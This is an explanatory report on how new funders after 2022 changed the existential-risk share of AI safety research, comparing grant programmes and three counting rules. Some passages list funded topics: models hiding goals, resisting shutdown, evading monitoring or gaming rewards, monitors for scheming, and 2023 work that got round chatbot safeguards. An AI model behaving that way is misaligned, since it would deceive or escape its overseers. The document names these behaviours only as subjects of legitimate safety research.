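# New funders and researchers in AI safety after 2022, and how far they reduced the existential-risk share

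## AI safety before 2023 and three ways to count its existential-risk share

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems and keep them doing what people intend. Researchers test whether models fail on unusual inputs (robustness), try to understand the computations inside neural networks (interpretability), and look for training methods that give systems the goals their designers intended (alignment). Some of this work concerns products already in use, and some concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Concern about existential risk from AI is old, but according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, formal work began only in the 2000s, when writers moved from speculative futurism to analyzing AI systems as rational agents,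 using decision theory.

Ordinary safety and existential safety overlap. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of a driverless car. A fix that stops the car from killing a pedestrian may also work on far more powerful systems and so reduce existential risk. Or it may fail on those systems and leave people with a false sense of security. Nobody can be sure in advance which fixes will carry over, so any estimate of how much of the field addresses existential risk depends on what the estimator chose to count.

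Until 2022, a few donors worried about extinction paid for most of the research called AI safety. Other foundations, governments, science agencies and companies have since brought in money and people. The existential-risk share is the part of the field's money, people or papers attributable to existential-risk motives. How far the newcomers reduced it depends first on how large it was before they came.

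### The money before 2023

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on a small research group's website, gives the earliest usable series. Spending was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, cites this post for a 2017 total of about $9 million, but the post's own figure is a forecast of $10.5 million, with a warning that the 2017 data are "a very loose guess".

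The usual figure for AI safety funding in 2019 is $40 million, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good. It averaged the 2017 to 2019 grants in the database of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, and added a share of what other donors gave. It guessed that those donors gave $30 million a year in total to long-term causes and movement-building, and divided that sum by impression. 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat the results as "extremely rough", and a single grant can affect them a lot. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. Averaged over three years, it would supply $10 million of the $40 million, unless the "minor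 adjustments" that 80,000 Hours mentions removed it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom McAleese also cites, gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

These figures are reasonable guides to how much existential-risk money there was, but they can't be used to measure its share of AI safety funding. AI Impacts counted only organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence" and left out mainstream computer science on verification and control because its relevance was hard to judge. 80,000 Hours left out every donor who does not identify their giving with effective altruism. Under rules like these, the existential-risk share is at or near 100% in any year, however much other AI safety work is funded.

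Calculating the existential-risk share requires an estimate of funding from other sources. The only such estimate for universities, by McAleese, puts academic AI safety funding from outside effective altruism between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million. The low end covers only academics who belong to the effective altruism community, while the high end includes university work less closely connected to advanced AI. If existential-risk funding is $40 million, its share is 98% using his best guess and 38% using his upper bound. These percentages are only illustrative, because the two inputs come from different years and leave out companies. But anyone who starts from the premise that existential-risk donors once paid for nearly all AI safety work is already using the low end of McAleese's range, which counts academic work narrowly.

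Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. McAleese counts about $336 million in AI safety grants from it since 2017, roughly 12% of everything it gave, though that total includes grants made after 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, has made grants since 2019. McAleese attributes $53 million to it, but about $30 million of that went out in 2023, so it was a much smaller funder before then than its total suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically around $25,000, often to individuals. About 40% of its 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' totals together counts some money twice.

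Single gifts could outweigh all of this. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese leaves the $665 million out of his chart, where it would dwarf every other bar. Annual totals depend heavily on whether one counts money when a donor gives it or when a researcher spends it. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, ran for five years. It counts as $11 million in 2021 by award date, or $2.2 million a year if spread evenly over the grant's term.

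### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the last large existential-risk funder to appear before 2023, opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months. It was a philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and aimed to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". *Announcing the Future Fund* set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, in the first year. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI.

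McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects from February to the beginning of August 2022, most of what 80,000 Hours had estimated for the whole of 2019. The grants ranged from $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, to $30,000 in prizes for adversarial robustness at a computer-vision conference, and included $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. He excludes later grants because recipients had to return many donations from the three months before the bankruptcy. He adds that even $32 million may be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants.

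FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Over the following years, the bankrupt estate also recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*. That sum covers charities of every kind, and it is unclear how much of it came from AI safety.

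*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million went to Anthropic, an AI company with a strong interest in safety. Counting the Anthropic money as safety funding makes FTX's contribution more than fifteen times the Future Fund's safety grants. It makes more sense to leave it out, because it was a stake in a company that builds and sells AI models, and only some of the money can have gone to safety research.

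The episode makes 2022 an awkward base year. Comparing 2023 with 2022 will show existential-risk money under pressure, partly because of a bankruptcy that had nothing to do with new funders. An average of several earlier years is a safer base.

In the same month that FTX failed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the mass public its first experience of a capable language model. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The new entrants, meaning the funders, research groups and researchers who took up AI safety after 2022, joined the field amid this publicity. Some may well have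 joined because of extinction risk, since that was the statement's only subject, but evidence is needed to establish their motives.

### Topic, funder and motive

There are three ways to decide whether work belongs to the existential-risk share. Under the topic rule, it belongs if it studies a problem that bears on existential risk. Under the funder rule, it belongs if an existential-risk funder pays for it, meaning one whose stated reason for supporting AI safety is to reduce existential risk. Under the motive rule, it belongs if the researchers do it to reduce existential risk.

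The topic rule depends on someone's choice of topics, although it looks the most objective. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) gathered 707 full-length preprints on alignment by the middle of 2022. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The two collections differ in period and method, but the forty-to-one gap comes mostly from their different definitions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that AI safety has no single authoritative definition.

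Experts disagree about individual topics too. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) treats robustness as an area of AI safety, alongside interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system infers what people want). Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores research on robustness to unfamiliar data at 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, at 3. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective.

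The funder rule needs much less judgement. Grant databases are public, and an outsider can sort hundreds of entries in a day. But the rule classifies work by the funder's purpose, which the researcher may not share.

Motive is the hardest to observe, and published papers are poor evidence for it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a well-known list of research problems for machine learning. Hendrycks, one of its four authors, later explained in a series of posts on "pragmatic AI safety" that they had written it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The series then discussed many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. Someone who classified the authors by the text of the 2021 paper could easily have missed this concern. Grant applications can mislead in the opposite direction, because applicants to an existential-risk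 funder have every reason to stress extinction, whether or not it worries them.

Researchers can also work on relevant topics without being motivated by existential safety. Critch and Krueger chose 29 research directions for their possible use to existential safety, but wrote that people seem likely to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons.

Suppose a university team studies adversarial robustness. It looks for tiny changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that make a model give a wrong answer, and trains models to withstand them. The team members find the problem interesting and have no concern about extinction, but an existential-risk funder pays for the work. The whole project counts toward the existential-risk share under the funder rule, and none of it does under the motive rule. The result under the topic rule depends on which list of topics is used. A list like Toner and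 Acharya's would include the project, while one that follows Critch's scores would exclude it.

Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and $330,000 each for David Wagner's at Berkeley and Zico Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon. It placed all three grants in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and described the work as a means to improve AI safety. These grants do not show what the professors themselves thought about extinction, and it would be wrong to assume that they were indifferent, so only the funder rule classifies the grants without further inquiry.

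The robustness grants total $2.09 million. Under the same heading, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.65 million over two years for MIRI, whose work counts as existential-risk work by any of the three rules. Reclassifying the robustness grants would therefore change the existential-risk total by almost as much as removing MIRI's grant.

### Ten projects, three shares

The table classifies ten invented projects of equal size. Under the narrow topic rule used here, a project counts only if it studies how an AI system might deceive its developers or escape their control, or the theory of such systems.

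| Project | Who pays | Researchers' main reason | Topic | Funder | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-profit studies whether models hide their goals | Existential-risk funder | Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Non-profit works on agent foundations | Existential-risk funder | Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. University team studies adversarial robustness | Existential-risk funder | Scientific interest | No | Yes | No |
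| 4. University team interprets image classifiers | Existential-risk funder | Scientific interest | No | Yes | No |
| 5. University team studies reward learning for household robots | Existential-risk funder | Better robots | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Doctoral student studies adversarial robustness | Science agency | Extinction | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Company team tests whether models resist shutdown | The company | Reliable products | Yes | No | No |
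| 8. Government team tests whether models evade monitoring | Government | National security | Yes | No | No |
| 9. University team studies fairness in lending | Science agency | Discrimination | No | No | No |
| 10. Company team protects users' private data | The company | Legal compliance | No | No | No |
| **Existential-risk share** | | | **40%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The spread from 30% to 50% understates how differently the rules classify the projects. All three count the two non-profits and exclude the lending and privacy projects, but whether each of the other six counts depends on the rule.

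The shares can also easily change when the research does not. If the topic list grows to include robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the topic share doubles from 40% to 80%. If an analyst instead decides that fairness and privacy are not AI safety and drops them, eight projects remain, and the original shares rise to 50%, 62.5% and 37.5%.

Another difficulty is that projects vary in size. McAleese gives a median of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, so a few very large grants dominate any share measured in money. The share of projects or people can be quite different under the same rule.

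The funder rule is usually the practical choice for counting money, since it needs only public records, but it can show a change when the work itself hasn't changed. If the two non-profits in the table kept their staff and research plans but switched to grants from a science agency, the funder share would drop from 50% to 30%, while the topic and motive shares would stay the same. The topic rule, with its list of topics spelled out, is better for measuring how much work goes into controlling advanced AI. The motive rule is better for predicting what researchers would turn to if their grants ended or their field went out of fashion.

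### Dilution and displacement

Even under a fixed counting rule, the existential-risk share can fall whether existential-risk work grows, shrinks or stays the same. Let E be the amount of existential-risk work and N the amount of all other AI safety work. The share is E / (E + N), and it falls whenever N grows by a larger factor than E.

Suppose a field has 100 units, 80 of which are existential-risk work, and some years later has 300 units, 120 of which are existential-risk work. Existential-risk work has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 80% to 40% because other work has grown ninefold, from 20 units to 180. This fall in share is called dilution, and it can happen even while existential-risk work grows.

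Displacement is a fall in the absolute amount of existential-risk work because newcomers take its people, money or attention. If the 80 units of existential-risk work had shrunk to 60 while the field grew to 300, its share would be 20%, and it would have lost a quarter of its effort as well as its majority. But the drop to 60 would not prove displacement, because funding can also disappear for other reasons, as when the Future Fund's grants stopped after FTX went bankrupt. If a loss like that cut existential-risk work from 80 units to 60 and the other 20 units were unchanged, the share would fall to 75% even with no newcomers.

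Displacement is hard to establish from totals because it requires showing that the newcomers caused existential-risk work to fall. That takes evidence of particular moves, such as researchers who left existential-risk projects for better-paid posts, or donors who withdrew on the grounds that governments had taken over. Newcomers could also slow the growth of existential-risk work without making it fall. For example, it might have reached 120 units with them but 140 without them. This is not displacement in the sense used here, but it is still a loss of 20 units, and it would not appear in a grants database.

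Researchers changing employers can further distort the measured share, and such moves began well before 2023. AI Impacts noted that several key researchers had left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending but perhaps did little for output. It estimated that a researcher who leaves a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI can cost about ten times as much. Suppose a researcher funded by one unit of existential-risk money moves to a company that spends ten units on the same work, and continues it for the same reason. Under the funder rule, existential-risk work shrinks by one unit and other work grows by ten. Under the motive rule, existential-risk work grows by nine units if measured in money and stays the same if measured in people.

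## Classifying grants from new foundations and AI companies

The funder rule is easy to apply to Open Philanthropy, which lists its AI safety grants under a heading about risks from advanced AI. Many private funders that entered the field after 2022 are harder to classify. Their calls for proposals use much of the same vocabulary as those of existential-risk funders, and some newcomers share donors and grantees with those funders. Classifying every new funder as unconnected to existential risk would overstate how far the existential-risk share fell.

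### Reading a funder's documents

The funder rule turns on a funder's stated reason for supporting AI safety. An estimator can look for that reason, and for signs of it, in four places:

1. The call for proposals lists the topics that the funder invites and those it rules out. The exclusions often tell more, since almost any funder will invite work on robustness.
2. Announcements, interviews and speeches give the stated reasons. These count most under the funder rule.
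3. The selectors' names reveal whose judgement decides. If most of them have a record of existential-risk work, that is evidence even when the call never mentions extinction.
4. The list of awards records what the money bought, which can differ from what the call asked for.

It helps to write down the evidence for and against classifying a grant as existential-risk funding before deciding, and to leave the classification open if the evidence is thin. In that case, the estimator should calculate the share twice, once with the grant classified as existential-risk funding and once with it classified as other funding. Silence about extinction is weak evidence against an existential-risk classification, because a funder may avoid the subject so as not to put off academics, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did in 2021.

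Each programme needs its own classification, because a funder's priorities can change from year to year. A programme that pools money from existential-risk funders and others should be split by contribution. If the contributors have not published their amounts, the split needs a low and a high estimate.

### Schmidt Sciences in 2024 and 2025

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. That autumn it invited proposals on the science of AI safety, due by 8 November. Jean-Charles (2024) shared the invitation with academic computer scientists in *Call for Proposals*, on the Computing Community Consortium's blog.

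The research agenda behind the call, Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), is mostly about testing. It covers how to design benchmarks that stay useful as models improve, whether results from small models carry over to large ones, and how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions during training. On the applied side, Schmidt Sciences wanted evaluations of the weaknesses that keep language models out of industries such as education and healthcare, including inaccuracy, defamation and breaches of privacy. It excluded catastrophic risk, in which it included chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, cyber-security capabilities, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and acquiring resources.

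This exclusion is good evidence against an existential-risk motive, but weaker than it looks. Schmidt Sciences left out some other topics partly because other grants would cover them. It expected a British government agency to fund formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property), and it promised separate grants for ethics and policy. It gave no reason for excluding catastrophic risk, so it may have expected other grants to cover that too. Still, a funder that mainly wanted to prevent extinction would probably not have left self-proliferation out of its first call.

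Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced awards to 27 projects in February 2025, averaging about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropy, companies and governments all underfunded the science of AI safety. Eric Schmidt spoke of a risk that AI systems "will act in ways that contradict human values and interests", a description that could cover anything from extinction to chatbots that give bad advice.

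The recipients held very different views. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had signed the statement on extinction. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI. A funder that gives to both evidently does not choose people by their opinion of extinction.

Some awards also went to topics the agenda had excluded. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, describes two at the University of Illinois. Kang was to measure how well AI agents carry out complex cyber-attacks, and Li was to build a test environment with "advanced red teaming algorithms", software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Five months earlier, Schmidt Sciences had ruled out research on cyber-security capabilities and the development of automated red-teaming, so classifying the programme by its list of exclusions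 would have misclassified both grants.

A second round followed within weeks. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 per project for research on reasoning models, which do extra computation while working out an answer. This time it excluded research on catastrophic risk only if the work had nothing to do with such models. The programme's page, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists 20 projects from this round but gives no total cost, which could be at most $10 million. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models. If that award was typical, the round cost about $6 million.

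The project titles allow a rough use of the narrow topic rule from the table of ten invented projects, which counts only work on how AI systems might deceive their developers or escape control. Three of the first 27 titles seem to qualify:

- a project on deception and misinformation
- one on scoring whether agents are aligned
- one on a guardrail described as a step towards "a Cautious Scientist AI"

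At least seven of the next 20 titles are on the topic, which raises its share from 11% to 35% between the two rounds. Three are about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, two are about monitoring or oversight, one is about whether models behave differently under observation, and one is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Titles are weak evidence, and another reader might count differently, though probably not by enough to reverse the increase.

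### The 2026 call

Schmidt Sciences renamed the programme the Science of Trustworthy AI and issued a much larger call in 2026, with a deadline of 17 May. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the new agenda, which also differs from the old one in subject.

| | 2024 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Central problem | Testing language models reliably | Understanding, measuring and preventing misalignment |
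| Systems with superhuman abilities | Absent | Part of one of three aims |
| Catastrophic risk | Excluded | Only certain direct tests of dangerous capabilities excluded, such as those needing security clearance |
| New methods to make models safer | Excluded | Invited, if they work beyond the cases that researchers trained them on |
| Social harms | Hate speech and defamation included | Fairness and bias excluded unless tied to the agenda |
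| Size of award | About $370,000 on average | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million |

Nearly every change brings the Schmidt programme closer to what existential-risk funders support. The new agenda uses "misalignment" to mean that a system's effective goals differ from what its developers or users intended. It covers how to oversee systems that outperform their supervisors, and how to control a model that behaves differently when it detects monitoring. It also refers to mesa-optimization, the idea that training could produce a system with its own objective. Researchers worried about existential risk developed that idea. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research begins with adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models and model transparency. The first two overlap with the Schmidt agenda. The third resembles a separate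 Schmidt pilot on interpretability, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website.

The stated reasons have changed less than the topics. The 2026 agenda does not mention extinction. Schmidt Sciences writes that misaligned behaviour can spread across millions of users, and that reliable behaviour would let society use AI for scientific discovery. Its examples come from systems already in use, such as models that flatter their users or exploit flaws in their instructions. It also argues on the programme's page that companies have weak incentives to pay for basic safety science, because the benefits are spread widely and may take years to arrive. These reasons would justify the programme without any appeal to extinction.

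Schmidt Sciences' selection process does little to settle how to classify its grants. The funder says that its own staff and external reviewers judge the proposals, but does not name them in its call. One criterion is a plausible argument that the project will "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems", without specifying which risks. The call also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many existential-risk researchers discuss their work, as *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*. This is evidence that the programme hoped to reach those researchers, but it is little evidence of motive, since a funder that wanted good research on oversight would advertise there whatever its reasons.

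On this evidence, Schmidt Sciences was not an existential-risk funder in its first two rounds, but its classification for 2026 should stay open. It dropped its general exclusion of catastrophic risk, perhaps because its leaders had come to take existential risk more seriously, or perhaps because deception and poor oversight had become practical problems that any funder of trustworthy AI would want to study. A clear statement of its reasons would help decide between the two explanations.

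The 2026 awards would also help, but Schmidt Sciences had not listed them on the programme's page by mid-September, although applicants were due to hear in the summer. Until it publishes them, any total for this call is a guess. The first round totalled $10 million, which just two awards of $5 million would match.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI opened *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million grant programme, in December 2023 "in partnership with Eric Schmidt". The programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

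The main concern was AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive within ten years and might "pose large risks". Current training depends on people who rate a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the answers became too complicated to check. For example, a person can't tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe. OpenAI therefore wanted research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, on using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and on reading a model's internal computations well enough to build a lie detector.

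The announcement of the Fast Grants did not mention extinction. But when OpenAI created the Superalignment team five months earlier, it warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and its chief executive had signed the statement on extinction that May. The contributors listed on the grants page include Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the FTX Future Fund, and Aleksander Madry, whose work on adversarial robustness Open Philanthropy had funded. These facts make a strong case for counting the grants as existential-risk funding, even though a company ran them and made money from the kind of system it warned about.

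Researchers may not share their funder's motive. OpenAI did not require grant applicants to have experience in alignment and said it was looking for people who would be working on it for the first time. An existential-risk funder that brings in groups with a purely scientific interest can raise the share of the field that existential-risk funders support while lowering the share motivated by existential risk.

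Who provided the money is also unclear. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says only that a portion came from Eric Schmidt. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on an effective altruism forum, claimed without citing evidence that half or more came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic ventures. If the commenter is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. An estimator who classifies funding by the programme's stated purpose would count all $10 million as existential-risk funding, but one who classifies it by each contributor's reasons could confidently count only OpenAI's part.

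OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Grants already made keep their classification, which depends on the reason for them at the time. Later OpenAI grants need to be classified afresh, and the $10 million is best treated as an announced budget until payment records confirm it. Other companies' fellowships also need to be classified separately. Anthropic announced one for safety researchers in late 2024, with its own staff as mentors, and an estimator would have to consult Anthropic's stated reasons before classifying it.

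### The AI Safety Fund and other pooled money

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with over $10 million, is a clearer example of a co-funded programme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the backers. Four are the AI companies that founded the Forum as their industry association: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Schmidt Sciences, two general-purpose foundations (Packard and Patrick J. McGovern) and Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

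Tallinn's money belongs in the existential-risk share under the funder rule, but the Forum does not say how much he gave. The companies' money is harder to classify. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction, which is good evidence of what they believed, though not proof. The fund's stated purpose is the broader one of promoting responsible development, minimising risks and making independent evaluations possible. A cautious low figure would include only Tallinn's contribution, while a high figure could also include the money from the companies whose leaders signed.

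In the second half of 2025 the Forum announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 new grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI systems, was to build monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. That grant would pass even the narrow topic rule. Other grants went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats and to Morgan State University for comparing how people perform cyber-security tasks with and without AI. Whether these count towards the existential-risk share depends on whether the topic list includes engineered pandemics and large cyber-attacks. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, treats pandemics as a global catastrophic risk, so an estimator who excludes the biological projects would be using a narrower definition than Open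 Philanthropy does.

An AI company and foundations again joined to fund research in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call of up to $10 million on the safety of large groups of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Awards are capped at $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners planned to name the winners in the autumn.

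The announcement emphasises new security problems and sudden bursts of economic activity. The full text, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is closer to existential-risk research than the announcement is. It invites tests of whether groups of agents can coordinate to resist shutdown, and it lists Critch and Krueger's 2020 report on existential safety among the earlier works that informed the call. This programme should also stay classified as undecided, because one citation among a dozen or so is weak evidence of motive and the partners have not published their separate contributions.

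| Programme | Sum | Evidence for an existential-risk motive | Evidence against | Verdict under the funder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI's warning of extinction; focus on superintelligence | Eric Schmidt's reasons unclear | Yes, at least for OpenAI's part |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million | Tallinn's money; company heads signed the extinction statement | Broad stated purpose; general foundations among the backers | Split, with unknown shares |
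| Schmidt Sciences, first round, 2025 | $10 million | Some grantees worried about extinction | Catastrophic risk excluded | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, second round, 2025 | At most $10 million | More work on deception and oversight | Same programme and similar stated reasons | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Not published | Misalignment and superhuman systems | No mention of extinction | Undecided |
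| Multi-agent call, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Resistance to shutdown; debt to existential-safety work | Emphasis on stability and security | Undecided |

The rows overlap with other totals. Eric Schmidt or Schmidt Sciences put money into the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call. Schmidt Sciences (2025) also joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government and also supported by companies. Adding these programmes to a figure for all of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety spending would count some dollars twice. It is safer to add up individual awards and note every contributor to each.

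Some large sums should be left out of the table, entirely or mostly. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced over $18 million in AI2050 fellowships that November, more than its first round of safety grants. The 28 fellows include people who design safer models, but also people who build AI scientists or apply AI to medicine. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported that another 28 fellows followed in 2026. Only the fellowships for safety research should be counted, so someone has to check each one.

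Pledges need even more care. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its controlling non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without specifying how much would go to each. The same month ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, which covers democracy, education, culture and work as well as security. Either sum could outweigh every programme in the table. Neither should be included in a total for AI safety research until an estimator can identify particular grants that paid for such research.

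### When companies fund research on their own products

Companies that pay for outside safety research have an interest in the results. A finding that a model helps people make weapons, or deceives its users, can delay a release or invite regulation. Companies could protect themselves by choosing harmless topics, preferring friendly researchers, or making it hard to publish bad news. They also control access to the models, which researchers may need for later projects.

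The AI Safety Fund lost one safeguard in 2025. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, had managed the fund from the start, but it announced in June that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum is the AI companies' own association, so it now runs a fund that pays people to evaluate its members' models. It describes its review process as rigorous and says that the fund exists partly to make independent evaluations possible, but in the announcement it does not name the reviewers or explain how they deal with conflicts of interest.

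OpenAI has been more specific. Its Superalignment team said at the launch of the Fast Grants that grantees' work would be shared publicly. OpenAI also said that its later contribution to the Alignment Project would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK alignment project*. This second promise is easier to believe because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, oversees the selection. Google DeepMind says that no single laboratory can solve multi-agent safety, and that making safety standards transparent requires a diverse community of independent researchers.

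Publication and outside selection guard against suppressed results and favouritism, but a company can still steer research through the topics it offers to fund. The multi-agent call excludes policy work with no technical element, as well as technical measures against the concentration of power. Either could be awkward for a large AI company. The partners describe the technical measures as a separate agenda. That explanation may well be sincere, since Schmidt Sciences also excludes policy and governance from its own 2026 call, which no company co-funds.

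Classifying a grant only by who pays for it can miss a conflict of interest. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon won one of the first Schmidt Sciences grants, to study why attacks designed for one AI model often work on others. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, which gave the programme access to its models. A database of funders would still record his grant as purely philanthropic. Kolter has, however, been willing to expose flaws in AI companies' products. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* notes that his 2023 research showed how to get round the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard.

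A company may fear extinction and also want customers to trust its products, and the same grant can serve both purposes, so a commercial interest does not settle the motive either. The estimator should record the conflict of interest separately and use the evidence of motive to decide whether the grant counts as existential-risk work. The conflict should affect the total only when the work turns out to be ordinary product development, which counts as neither existential-risk work nor other AI safety research.

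## Classifying grants from governments and science agencies

Public money is harder to classify than private money because governments usually give several reasons for spending it. A minister may cite growth and public trust while the programme's lead scientist cites the risk of systems that nobody can control. Companies and foundations also pay into public programmes, so the agency named on a grant may not have supplied all the money.

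Two co-funded programmes show how much results can differ between the funder rule and the topic rule. An existential-risk funder helped pay for the American programme, but most of its first grants went to research on robots, vehicles and other engineered systems. The British programme gets money from governments and companies, although its subject is close to what existential-risk funders support.

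### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal agency for basic research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. A learning-enabled system, such as a driverless car, has machine learning among its components. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two financial years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a closely linked foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and listed it, like its earlier robustness grants, under potential risks from advanced AI. An existential-risk researcher told colleagues online that the call came "after a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential.

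NSF asked applicants to state exactly what safety meant for their system, describe the conditions in which it would hold, and test the claim rigorously. It invited work on robustness to extreme events, on monitoring for unexpected behaviour, and on interpreting the internal logic of trained models. Its examples of undesirable behaviour were mostly ordinary failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, but they also included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about.

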